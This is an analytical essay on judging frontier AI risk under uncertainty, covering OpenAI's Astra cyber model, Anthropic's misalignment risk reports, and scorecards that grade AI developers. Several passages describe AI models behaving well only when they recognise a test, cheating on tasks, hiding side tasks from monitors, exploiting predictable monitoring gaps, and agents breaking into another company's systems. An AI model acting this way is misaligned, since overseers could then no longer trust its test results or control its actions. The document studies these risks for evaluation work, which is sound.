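Some of the delay had a different cause. OpenAI's agents had earlier broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI responded by pausing some training of its latest models for two weeks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI cited both the break-in and the doubts about Astra as reasons for going more slowly. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the delay the rule alone would have caused.

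The same post describes a small "cannot rule out" rule for daily use. When automated monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to classify Astra as Critical. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on a public test of its ability to exploit known flaws. OpenAI suspected that test material had got into the model's training data, so it built another test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also used two flaws that nobody had reported before. In separate tests led by experts, it broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened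 operating system.

The doubt lasted 25 days, and the model turned out to be Critical. If OpenAI had recorded it as High in August, the company might have spent those weeks developing it under weaker controls. OpenAI later released the model as GPT-6 Astra, the company's first to reach the Critical level, according to its system card.

One success doesn't show how often the rule raises a false alarm, and the rule would have equally delayed a model that turned out to be harmless. Caution also has drawbacks when the alarm is justified. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admits the limits will block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own weaknesses. OpenAI also expects its monitors to interrupt some long tasks that have little to do with security.

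OpenAI's actions did not fully match its 2025 framework, in which it promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August it still described a revision as future work, while smaller training runs continued under the new controls. OpenAI could fairly answer that Astra was only possibly Critical at that point, and that the new controls were the standard. But the rule is supposed to treat a possible crossing as a real one, and it protects less if the company decides during the emergency how much work has to stop.

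### Precaution at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic had used similar reasoning in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards against theft of the model and its misuse for weapons. The company had not established that the model needed these safeguards but, unlike with earlier models, could not rule out the need.

A precaution works only where the safeguards are running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons were missing from the contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic did not notice the gap for 11 months. During that time, in a February 2026 report, it rated part of its chemical and biological risk as "very low", which it later changed to "low". No test of the model could have revealed the mistake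 in the original rating, because the fault lay in the missing filters.

Google DeepMind's framework builds a margin of safety into the tests themselves by providing for early-warning tests, which should raise an alert before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. If the dangerous level were 14 of the 20 hacking tasks and the alert level were six, the model that solved nine would trigger the alert. The company could then start preparing safeguards without claiming that the model was already dangerous.

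The margin between the early warning and the threshold must be wider than the improvement from one round of tests to the next. If each new model solves about four more tasks than the last, a margin of eight tasks gives the company time to prepare. If one model solves five tasks and the next solves 15, the first warning comes after the model has passed the threshold. A company that can't predict the size of the next improvement can't be sure its margin is wide enough. An early warning therefore reduces the need to judge uncertain cases but doesn't remove it.

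### Whether anything can be ruled out

No test can prove that a model lacks an ability, because someone may always find a better way to bring it out. If a framework requires safeguards whenever a developer "cannot rule out" an ability, and that phrase means "cannot prove absent", the requirement applies to every model. Developers will then either add safeguards they don't need or find reasons to ignore the requirement.

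But a company can rule out that a model has reached the threshold without being certain. The probability only has to be so low that the safeguards would cost more than the harm they would prevent on average. Suppose the safeguards would cost $100 million in delays and lost sales, and would prevent an average of $10 billion in harm if the model had reached the threshold. They are worth the money if the probability that it has is above 1% ($100 million / $10 billion). The company could announce before testing that "ruled out" means a probability below 1%, and say what results would justify that conclusion.

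By the same calculation, if the possible harm were $1 trillion, the limit would fall to 0.01%. Testing would then be pointless, because a few weeks of evidence could hardly support such a small probability, and the company should simply apply the safeguards. The rule would not be triggering too often, because the safeguards cost little compared with the harm they might prevent.

The complaint is more convincing when the tests are too easy. Testers often rule out a dangerous ability by showing that a model fails at simpler versions of the task. Once a model passes all of them, the results can't show whether it is just below the threshold or far above it. Anthropic seems to have reached this point with automated research, where AI systems do the work of AI researchers. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) observes that the company's best task-based tests have saturated, so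 they no longer register improvement. If every leading model passes every test, a "cannot rule out" rule will apply to all of them, and developers will need harder tests to tell which precautions are unnecessary. OpenAI's new test for Astra was a response to this kind of problem.

Commercial pressure tempts developers to relax the rule instead. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model with weaker ones. OpenAI must first confirm the release, announce the change, judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions prevent an unannounced change, but the company's precautions still depend partly on what its least careful competitor does.

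In February 2026, Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy after finding that its capability thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. A summary by hugobowne, *Section 2*, describes the new policy as putting less weight on whether tests rule a threshold in or out, and more on an overall assessment of risk. A later version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July and has a chapter on the reports that contain these assessments.

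In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes, so outsiders have to trust it. Holden Karnofsky, who began pushing for the new version in February 2025, replied on the LessWrong copy of the post that the process was long and difficult, nothing like revising a promise at will. He would keep some friction in the process, but he doesn't think people should presume that loosening a commitment is wrong.

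GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* narrowly sides with Anthropic, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right. A threshold that nobody can measure gives little protection, but when a company replaces it with an overall judgement, outsiders lose a fixed point for judging whether the company has broken its word.

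In a later review, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz predicts that companies will respond to the spirit of their rules. If a model crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he expects the company to rewrite the threshold or ignore the crossing. He also expects companies to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed a threshold, even when it hasn't. This may lead to sensible decisions in easy cases. But the "cannot rule out" rule exists for cases in which nobody can tell whether a model is harmless, and a company's general impression is least reliable in those cases.

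### Anthropic's written case for low risk

Anthropic first published a full written argument of this kind in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions to be "very low, but not fully negligible". *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, by one of the report's authors, explains how they reached this conclusion. They listed the critical actions a model would have to take, such as tampering with safety research, and then collected a few dozen loosely organised claims about why each was unlikely. Anthropic used almost the same phrase for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

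Anthropic's August 2026 report is 186 pages long and has a more formal structure. Mowshowitz lists its eight main claims. The report defines a model as misaligned if its internal processing could affect its behavior and would strike a fully informed, reasonable person as unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's guidelines. Anthropic calls misalignment "pervasive" if it would appear in many situations, and "context-dependent" if it would appear only under conditions so narrow that tests might miss it.

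| Subject of the claim | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|
| Models have a strong ability to act without detection | Unlikely |
| Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| Severe pervasive misalignment exists and nobody knows | Very unlikely |
| Expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment | Low, with less confidence |
| Staff would mitigate harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
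| Staff would mitigate harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| The list of ways in which harm could happen | Sufficient |
| Risk from misalignment that someone creates deliberately | Low |

Words like these are hard to combine because readers attach different numbers to them. British intelligence analysts use "unlikely" to mean 25% to 35%, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses it for anything from 0% to 33%. A reader who applied the British definition to the first claim would infer at least a 25% chance that the models could act without detection, but Anthropic may have had a much smaller figure in mind. Mowshowitz doubts that any strict definition separates "very low" from "low" and "medium" risk, and calls the overall conclusion "kind of vibey".

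Anthropic combines the claims by splitting the risk into parts and adding them up. For each kind of misalignment, the expected harm is the probability that it exists, times the harm it would do, times the share of that harm that nobody prevents. Suppose "very unlikely" means 5%, "somewhat likely" means 60%, and unknown pervasive misalignment always leads to a catastrophe unless someone mitigates it. The chance of a catastrophe from this source is then the 5% chance that the misalignment exists times the 40% chance that nobody mitigates it, or 2%.

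That calculation depends heavily on the first claim. If models can act without detection, hidden misalignment becomes more probable and mitigation less probable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the first claim is wrong, and that the two figures would then be 30% and 90% instead of 5% and 40%. The chance of a catastrophe would be 27% in that case, and the overall chance would be 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 27%, or 4.5%. More than half of this comes from the case in which the first claim fails, which is left out when 5% is simply multiplied by 40%.

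Anthropic accepts in its report that many of the other claims would fail if the first did, and lists a mistake about hidden abilities among its main concerns. It also warns that abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow.

A similar difficulty affects Anthropic's argument that a model would probably have to try something harmful many times before it succeeded, and that staff would catch it at least once. If monitors have a 20% chance of catching each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability of catching at least one in 20 is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. But if the model makes all its attempts where nobody monitors it, the probability is zero. The report acknowledges that a model with enough knowledge of its situation could predict some of the gaps in monitoring. Predictable gaps could undo the argument, although random misses would do it little damage. Mowshowitz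 also points to a second filter that greatly reduces false alarms but in two cases discarded most of the real problems.

Developers can assess only the dangers they have thought of, so they rely on the claim that their list is sufficient. Anthropic describes eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model copying itself to outside computers, and explains why each is unlikely or why staff would stop it. Mowshowitz objects that this is weak evidence about a ninth pathway, because the company designed its defences with these eight in mind. ai.rud.is also points out that the report has no chapter on offensive hacking and gives it no rating, although hacking was the danger that had just caused OpenAI to slow down.

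### What "low" means after "very low"

Anthropic rated the overall risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low" in August 2026, up from "very low" in February. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) links the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. According to the report, the arguments probably still supported "very low", but Anthropic chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. Anthropic gives the same explanation in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1.

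This is more cautious than putting an uncertain risk in the middle of a scale or leaving its rating unchanged. But it makes "low" ambiguous in the same way as a 3 in a risk table, because "low" can now mean either a low risk backed by good evidence or a seemingly very low risk backed by doubtful evidence.

The claims support even the direction of the change less clearly than they seem to. As Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately created misalignment as "low", and a total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. So the total could not have been "very low" even without the extra caution. Several low risks may also add up to more than a low total. If "low" means less than 1%, three separate risks of 0.8% each come to about 2.4%. After reading the same evidence, Mowshowitz leans towards "medium".

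A rating can also stay the same when confidence in it falls. Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low" in August, but according to ai.rud.is, it is noticeably less confident in that rating now that the best tests have saturated. A reader who compared only the ratings in the two reports would miss this change.

Outside reviewers have assessed the risk rating separately from the quality of the evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, separately grades the rigour of Anthropic's reasoning, the information Anthropic provided and its own agreement with the conclusion. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR says it would probably have disagreed with "very low" given the evidence Anthropic originally offered. For disease outbreaks, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *What is a Qualitative Risk Assessment* similarly pairs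 a level of risk with a level of confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence, the gaps in it and how well different lines of evidence agree. Adding a statement of low confidence to the "low" rating in Anthropic's report would have given readers much more information.

### Models that suspect a test

Much of the evidence for a low rating comes from tests in which models behaved well, but a model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose, for example, that 10% of new models are dangerous and that safe models always pass the tests. Suppose also that dangerous models pass 10% of the time if they don't realise they are being tested, and every time if they do.

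| How often a dangerous model recognises the test | How often it passes | Chance that a model that passed is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10% | 1.1% |
| Half the time | 55% | 5.8% |
| 80% of the time | 82% | 8.4% |
| Always | 100% | 10% |

The test result is the same in every row, but its value as evidence depends on how often dangerous models recognise the test. A pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to 1.1% if they never recognise it, but leaves the chance at 10% if they always do. An assessor who has no idea how often they recognise it can say only that the chance lies somewhere between those two figures.

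Assessors need to know how often a *dangerous* model detects that it is being tested, but they can't measure this on models that may all be safe. Anthropic argues that awareness of being tested only partly undermines its tests. Mowshowitz replies that it undermines them much more if a model is dangerously misaligned, since that model has the most to gain from behaving differently during tests.

An experiment in the August report supports him. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means, including cheating. This model cheated significantly less when researchers presented a set of impossible coding tasks as a test for cheating, and in its reasoning it often mentioned that the test was measuring honesty. The same framing made no significant difference to the version without this training. A pass on such a test could therefore be misleading, because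 the score-seeking model was the one that behaved better when it recognised the test. The experiment used one model with an artificial habit, so the size of the effect may not carry over to others.

OpenAI's tests of Astra are open to a similar doubt. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI regards this as a sign that Astra is better aligned, and it may well be. But a model that recognised the trap would also have scored zero, so the score cannot show which explanation is right.

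Models can also mistake a real environment for a simulation, and a model that does so might do real damage while thinking that nothing was at stake. Its good behaviour in tests would then be poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, even if it had no wish to deceive anyone. A letter to Anthropic from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, raises a case in which Claude Mythos 5 convinced itself that a real environment was a simulation. The letter also asks about a review of 141,006 test runs in which Anthropic found three security incidents.

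Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing secret side tasks without detection. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The finding bears directly on the claim that models are unlikely to have a strong ability to act without detection, which much of the August argument depends on. If that claim becomes less certain, the plausible range for the overall risk widens, mostly at the top, but it could widen considerably and the risk could still be described as "low".

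## How scorecards rate interventions and companies with missing evidence

Funders often use scorecards to decide which AI safety work to pay for, and outside organisations often use them to grade developers on how carefully they manage risk. The scorer rates each option on several criteria, weights each rating by how much the criterion matters, and adds up the results. If there is no evidence on a criterion, the scorer needs a rule for handling the gap, and the choice of rule can change the ranking.

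### Weights and default rules

*Your tools aren't perfect* includes an example that weights estimated cost-effectiveness at 60%, strength of evidence at 20% and potential scale at 20%. Suppose a funder uses these weights to compare two ways of monitoring AI agents, rating each criterion from 0 to 10. An established method gets 5 for cost-effectiveness, 9 for evidence and 5 for scale, for a total of 0.6 × 5 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.2 × 5 = 5.8. A new method gets 5, 2 and 5, for a total of 4.4. The established method's 5 for cost-effectiveness is based on years of use, but the new method got a 5 because nobody knows how cost-effective it is. That 5 supplies 3 of the new method's 4.4 points.

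Charity Entrepreneurship's *Weighted Factor Model* describes how the organisation used such a scorecard in 2019 and 2020 to choose ideas for new charities. The organisation told researchers who had 20 hours for an idea to answer every guide question, "even if tentatively", and to update their ratings as evidence came in. This avoids blanks, but a tentative answer counts as much in the total as a firm one. Charity Entrepreneurship says one flaw of the method is that it can make non-numerical data look numerical, and it gave the model only a quarter to a half of the weight in its final decisions.

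Criteria whose numbers vary widely can outweigh the others, as potential scale does at first in *Your tools aren't perfect*. Charity Entrepreneurship prevents this by converting ratings to z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a rating is from the average. An average option gets 0. Filling gaps with average ratings makes the ratings look less varied, which moves the z-scores of non-average ratings further from 0. With the ten risks whose five gaps became 3s, the z-score of the risk rated 5 would rise from 1.4 to 2, although nobody has learned anything new about that risk.

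Other default rules are deliberately pessimistic. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* rates problems on three factors. Scale is how much better the world would be if people solved the problem, neglectedness is how few resources go towards it, and solvability is the share of it that doubling those resources would solve. A two-point difference on any factor represents a tenfold difference, so adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the quantities they represent.

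A scorer who finds almost no spending on a problem might give it 12 for neglectedness, the score for $100,000 a year or less. 80,000 Hours instead assumes that at least $1 million is being spent unless a comprehensive search has shown otherwise, because even obscure problems usually attract somebody's attention. This limits the score to 10. For solvability, it assumes that an intervention isn't very effective, then looks for evidence otherwise. Both defaults rest on a view about what is usually true, which is a better basis than the middle of the scale, though they can still be badly wrong about an unusual problem.

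80,000 Hours gives a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same score, 6 out of 8, as a certainty of solving 10% of it. This is a reasonable rule for comparing average results. As with severity levels, averaging the points instead would give a very different answer. If the other 90% of outcomes solve only 0.01% of the problem, which scores 0, the average is 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.8 points. That score corresponds to solving about 0.025% of the problem, roughly 400 times less than the actual average of about 10%.

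### When equal scores hide a reason to investigate

Even a correct average doesn't show whether learning more would be worthwhile. Suppose a funder can pay for one of two safety projects. Project A reliably prevents 10 units of harm. Project B uses a new technique that is equally likely to prevent 20 units or none. Both prevent 10 units on average, so they get the same score, and a funder who has to choose today and cares only about the average can pick either.

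Now suppose a trial costing 1 unit would reveal whether B works. Half the time B works, so the funder chooses it and gets 20. The other half, the funder chooses A and gets 10. The average is 15, or 14 after paying for the trial. The value of information is the gain from being able to change a decision after learning something. Here it is 5 units, so the trial is worth buying at any price below that.

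The next table changes what B might yield, while A still yields 10 and the trial still costs 1.

| What B yields, with equal chances | B's average | Best average without a trial | Average with a trial, after its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 20 | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| 8 or 12 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 or 18 | 9 | 10 | 13 |
| 0 or 8 | 4 | 10 | 9 |

Reducing uncertainty is worth paying for only when the answer could change the choice. If B yields 0 or 18, a trial is well worth its cost, but B scores lower than A, so a funder who goes by the scores will never look at it again. The funder is also very unsure about B if it yields 0 or 8, but then a trial is a waste because A is better either way.

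The trial also has to be reliable. If it gives the right answer 80% of the time, a positive result means B is worth 16 on average, and the funder ends up with 12 after costs. At 60%, the trial's benefit only covers its cost. Trials of AI safety techniques may be unreliable because a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

A criterion for strength of evidence can make the problem worse. In the monitoring example, it put the untested method 1.4 points behind the established one. That penalty may be sensible for someone about to install one of them permanently, but it counts against the option that most needs studying when the decision is what to study next. 80,000 Hours recognises the value of information as a reason to explore neglected problems, and suggests that scorers can include it under scale.

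### Surveys of safety measures

Scores for AI safety measures mostly come from expert opinion, because there is little evidence on how well the measures work. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) catalogues measures but does not evaluate their effectiveness or cost. Saeri and colleagues did not ask their Delphi experts which measures would work, and suggest a separate Delphi study to answer that question.

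*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), an early survey, asked 51 experts whether leading AI companies should adopt each of 50 practices, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities. Answers ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), with 0 for "neither agree nor disagree". The survey handled missing knowledge fairly well by offering "I don't know" as a separate option. About 4% of all answers were "I don't know", but the share was 25.5% for enterprise risk management (managing risks across a whole organisation under a standard framework) and 22.2% for notifying affected parties before releasing a powerful model.

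Schuett and colleagues left these answers out of the averages. We can calculate from their published counts what the averages would have been if the same people had ticked the midpoint instead.

| Practice | "I don't know" | Average and rank as published | Average and rank with "I don't know" as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following security standards | 13.7% | 1.48 (21st) | 1.27 (30th) |
| Enterprise risk management | 25.5% | 1.00 (44th) | 0.75 (46th) |

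If unsure answers had been recorded as the midpoint, security standards would have fallen nine places because of seven such answers. Enterprise risk management had more unsure answers but would have fallen only two places, because fewer practices had averages close to its own. The share of experts at the midpoint for enterprise risk management would have risen from 12% to 37%, which a reader might have mistaken for indifference.

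Leaving out the unsure answers also means assuming that these experts would have answered like the others if they had known more. That seems reasonable for enterprise risk management. Schuett and colleagues say they should have explained the term better, and suspect that many respondents didn't recognise it. The assumption would be less reasonable if respondents were unsure because they had looked into a practice and found the evidence inconclusive.

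An option can disappear from a ranking if too few people rate it. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 experts to rate areas of technical safety research from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability (how much progress another $10 million would bring within two years). The researchers multiplied the two averages to get a score for "promise". Experts could answer "I don't know" and were encouraged to skip areas they didn't know well, so some of the 105 areas got very few ratings. The researchers dropped the 29 areas with two or fewer ratings for either question.

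One dropped area was testing whether AI can automate AI research. The other areas in its category all ranked in the top 30, so it may well have been promising too. All the areas under privacy and fairness were also dropped. O'Brien and colleagues list the exclusions in an appendix, but a funder who reads only the ranking could easily mistake a missing area for an unpromising one.

The minimum of three ratings also allowed some very uncertain scores. The top area, predicting which abilities will emerge as models grow, scored 21.25 based on three importance ratings, all 5s, and four tractability ratings. A fourth importance rating of 3 would have lowered its score to 19.1 and put it in a tie for fourth place. O'Brien and colleagues print the number of ratings beside each score and advise readers to treat the results as directional.

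A middle score can also come from disagreement among respondents, as it did for some risks in the Delphi study. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports the views of 59 people who attended a summit in 2026. They rated, again from −2 to 2, whether people working on existential risk should put fewer or more resources into various problems. The average for takeover by misaligned AI was −0.14, or roughly "no change". But people who expected AI to be able to do over 90% of jobs by 2032 leaned towards more resources, and those who expected this later leaned substantially towards fewer.

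Different readings of the question may have contributed. One commenter guessed that some people assumed the total budget was fixed, so more for one problem meant less for another, while others voted to increase everything. A funder who read −0.14 as "about right" would miss both the disagreement over timing and the possibility that people were answering different questions.

### Three ways to score a company's silence

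The evidence missing from a company's rating is often something the company knows but hasn't published. A scorer can count missing evidence as zero, give it a middle score, or leave the criterion out. Suppose company X publishes evidence on five equally weighted criteria and scores 50% on each. Company Y scores 80% on three of them and publishes nothing about the other two.

| Rule for silence | Company X | Company Y |
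|---|---|---|
| Counts as zero | 50% | 48% |
| Counts as 50% | 50% | 68% |
| Left out of the average | 50% | 80% |

Y comes second under the first rule and first under the other two. The rules also affect whether Y benefits from publishing more. If its practices on the two missing criteria deserve 20% each, full disclosure would bring its total to 56%, which is higher than its score when silence counts as zero but lower than its score under either of the other rules. A company that expects a middle score for silence does best to publish only the practices that would score above the middle.

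Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), at the non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 developers' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used the strictest rule, giving 0% for any criterion that a framework didn't mention. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Seven of the 12 got 0% for involving internal auditors. Their frameworks don't commit to using them, but the companies may still have some.

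Stelling and colleagues treated companies with no framework differently, leaving them out of the ranking. They name eight, including Mistral, which had promised a framework, and DeepSeek, which hadn't. Giving these eight a score of zero would move Cohere, which did publish a framework, from last place to 12th of 20 and cut the median from 18% to about 11%.

Stelling and colleagues also counted only what was in the framework, so a practice that a company had described elsewhere received no credit. For example, Anthropic described open-ended testing for unknown dangers in 2022, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether this was a lasting practice or an experiment that had ended. The narrower scope also stops large companies from gaining marks simply by publishing more, but it affects the ranking. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, which used broader evidence,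 gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference partly to Meta's more explicit commitments and Google DeepMind's vaguer wording.

### Expert grades in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is less mechanical. For the July edition, seven experts studied evidence on 37 indicators and graded nine companies in up to six areas, deciding for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the area grades.

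The Future of Life Institute's scorecard had no fixed rule for missing evidence, and companies with similar gaps got different grades. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had no published safety framework, yet Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D− for frameworks while DeepSeek and Mistral got an F. The institute says the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflect Chinese regulation. DeepSeek is also Chinese, so regulation alone can't explain the difference.

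This inconsistency had little effect on the overall ranking. A D− is worth 0.7 points and frameworks are one of six areas, so an F would have lowered Z.ai's and Alibaba's overall scores by only about 0.1 points each, leaving them ahead of xAI, at 0.65. Omitting the frameworks grade for all four companies would also not have moved any of them past a company outside the group. It's much harder to tell how much missing information lowered grades in the other areas, because the experts weighed the indicators in their heads.

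Not answering the Index's survey can also lower a company's score in two ways. Future of Life Institute sent the survey to fill gaps in the public evidence, so a company that doesn't answer loses a chance to supply some, and answering was itself one of the indicators. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't answer. xAI, which had answered for every earlier edition, fell from fourth place to seventh in this one, although its missing answers may explain only part of the drop.

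### Whether silence should count as failure

The best argument for scoring silence as zero is that companies control what outsiders see, so any other rule lets them improve a grade by withholding bad news. Public pressure to report can also change what companies do. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites research on a British rule that required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions. Those companies then cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar European ones. However, that rule legally required companies to publish a measured quantity, and a low mark on a scorecard is a weaker incentive.

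A silent company may still be managing its risks well. *Unmitigated?* found that 32% of the world's 100 largest companies did not publicly acknowledge any AI risk. It calls disclosure an imperfect proxy, because a company may manage a risk without discussing it, perhaps to keep a competitive advantage, or may discuss a risk without managing it. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which had committed to sharing test results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual document reporting them.

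Raters can infer more from a company's silence when companies with good practices usually publish them. Suppose half of all companies have independent safety auditors, and companies without them never claim to. If 80% of those with auditors mention it, only 17% of the silent companies have them, so a score near zero is a fair guess. If only 20% mention it, 44% of the silent companies have auditors, and a zero is badly wrong for those companies.

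Scoring missing evidence as zero is easiest to justify for things that are easy and normal to publish, such as a safety framework. It's much harder to justify for the security measures that protect a model from theft, since publishing details could help an attacker. The Future of Life Institute doesn't grade spending on those measures because companies rarely disclose it. This treats all companies alike, but a company's overall grade then leaves out one of the things a regulator would most want to know.

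Whether missing evidence should score zero also depends on what the score is meant to measure. Stelling and colleagues assess what companies have committed to in writing, so zero is correct for a commitment that a company hasn't written down. Cohere's 8% becomes misleading when a reader takes it as an estimate of how safely the company works. The Future of Life Institute aims to grade safety practices themselves, and it acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice.

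Asking the company costs little, like the funder's trial, but companies often don't answer. Five of nine companies answered the Index survey. Saeri and colleagues reached 173 companies by email to ask for corrections and missing documents, and 16 replied.

When a company won't answer, the scorer can still show how much evidence the grade is based on. Charity Navigator puts a note such as "3 of 4 beacons complete" beside a charity's star rating to show which areas it could not evaluate. A regulator who saw an F beside "2 of 6 areas disclosed" would know to demand the missing documents first. If the company had disclosed everything and still got an F, the regulator could start by examining its practices.

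## Ratings given as intervals or full distributions

An assessor can show how much they know by giving a lower and an upper value instead of one number. In the refund company's risk table, wrong refunds could stay at 3 while the runaway agent became "1 to 5", so readers could tell them apart. Intervals also distinguish the help desk (8% to 17%) from the coding agent with the untested filter (0.5% to 40%), although both average about 12%.

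A full distribution, like the one the Delphi experts gave by dividing 100 points among five levels, shows more than a range. The coding agent's range includes 12%, which its assessor thinks is wrong whether or not the filter works. Readers can see this only if the assessor gives both possibilities and their probabilities, 70% and 30%.

### Carrying a range through a matrix

Suppose an assessor at the power company rates the likelihood of harm from a new AI agent as 1 to 4 and its severity as 2 to 5. Under interval arithmetic, the rules for calculating with ranges, the lowest possible score is 1 × 2 = 2 and the highest is 4 × 5 = 20. That range includes green, yellow and red scores on the company's grid, so the matrix can't give this risk a single colour, which is the right result when the assessor knows so little.

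A manager who wants one number may use the midpoints instead, which give 2.5 × 3.5 = 8.75. That is yellow, the same colour the risk would have received if likelihood and severity had each been rated 3. An organisation gains very little from collecting ranges unless it keeps them in its summaries. It would also do better to collect ranges of probabilities and dollar amounts, since multiplying ordinal levels is as doubtful for ranges as for single ratings.

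The result also depends on whether likelihood and severity are related. The next table is for an assessor who thinks the four levels in each range are equally likely.

| Relation between likelihood and severity | Possible scores | Average score | Chance of a 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 2 to 20 | 8.75 | 6% |
| Both rise together | 2, 6, 12 or 20 | 10 | 25% |
| One rises as the other falls | 5, 8 or 9 | 7.5 | 0% |

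The midpoint calculation gives the right average only if likelihood and severity are unrelated. If the agent's common failures are mild and its severe ones are rare, the last row applies and every possible score is yellow. If a more capable agent would both fail more often and do more damage, the second row applies, and the worst score is four times as likely as in the first row.

Ignoring a relation between two quantities can also make a result look more uncertain than it is. Suppose a company expects an agent to cause 10 to 30 incidents next year, and knows that a monitor would stop exactly half of them, leaving 5 to 15. Subtracting the second range from the first by the usual rules gives a reduction of anywhere from −5 to 25, where a negative value would mean that the monitor added incidents. The real reduction is 5 to 15, because both ranges depend on the same unknown number of incidents.

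### Stating the confidence level

A range means little unless the assessor says how likely it is to contain the truth. Suppose two engineers have the same bell-shaped belief about the number of incidents next year, centred on 5. One writes "4 to 6", the range she is 50% sure of, and the other writes "2 to 8", the range he is 95% sure of. A reader who sees only the ranges will think the first engineer knows much more.

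A form that asks for intervals can set the confidence level in advance or ask experts to state it. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, ask experts for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. Analysts can then convert everyone's answers to the same confidence level.

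Combining two ranges changes the level. If the agent's likelihood and severity ranges are both 80% ranges and are unrelated, the chance that both are right is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. The score may still fall between 2 and 20 when one of them is wrong, so the combined range should have a level above 64%. How far above depends on what the assessor believes about values outside the ranges, which the form didn't cover.

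### What ranges capture and what they cost

Asking for ranges can expose answers that have no real belief behind them, as it did in Gouret's work on share prices. For AI risk, the most relevant evidence comes from a small SaferAI study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would help criminals attack small and medium-sized companies with ransomware. They gave ranges for the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance that each step would succeed, and the damage. In the combined results, the mean loss was above the 75th percentile of the distribution because a few very bad possibilities had pulled it up. Asking each expert for one typical figure could easily have missed those possibilities.

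The ranges also gave some indication of which experts recognised they might be wrong. Someone whose estimate is far from everyone else's should usually give a wider range. Murray and colleagues measured the correlation between this distance and the width of the range for each expert. It varied from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts seem to have adjusted their ranges sensibly, while others hardly did. This tests only how well their ranges fit the group's opinion, and the whole group could be wrong.

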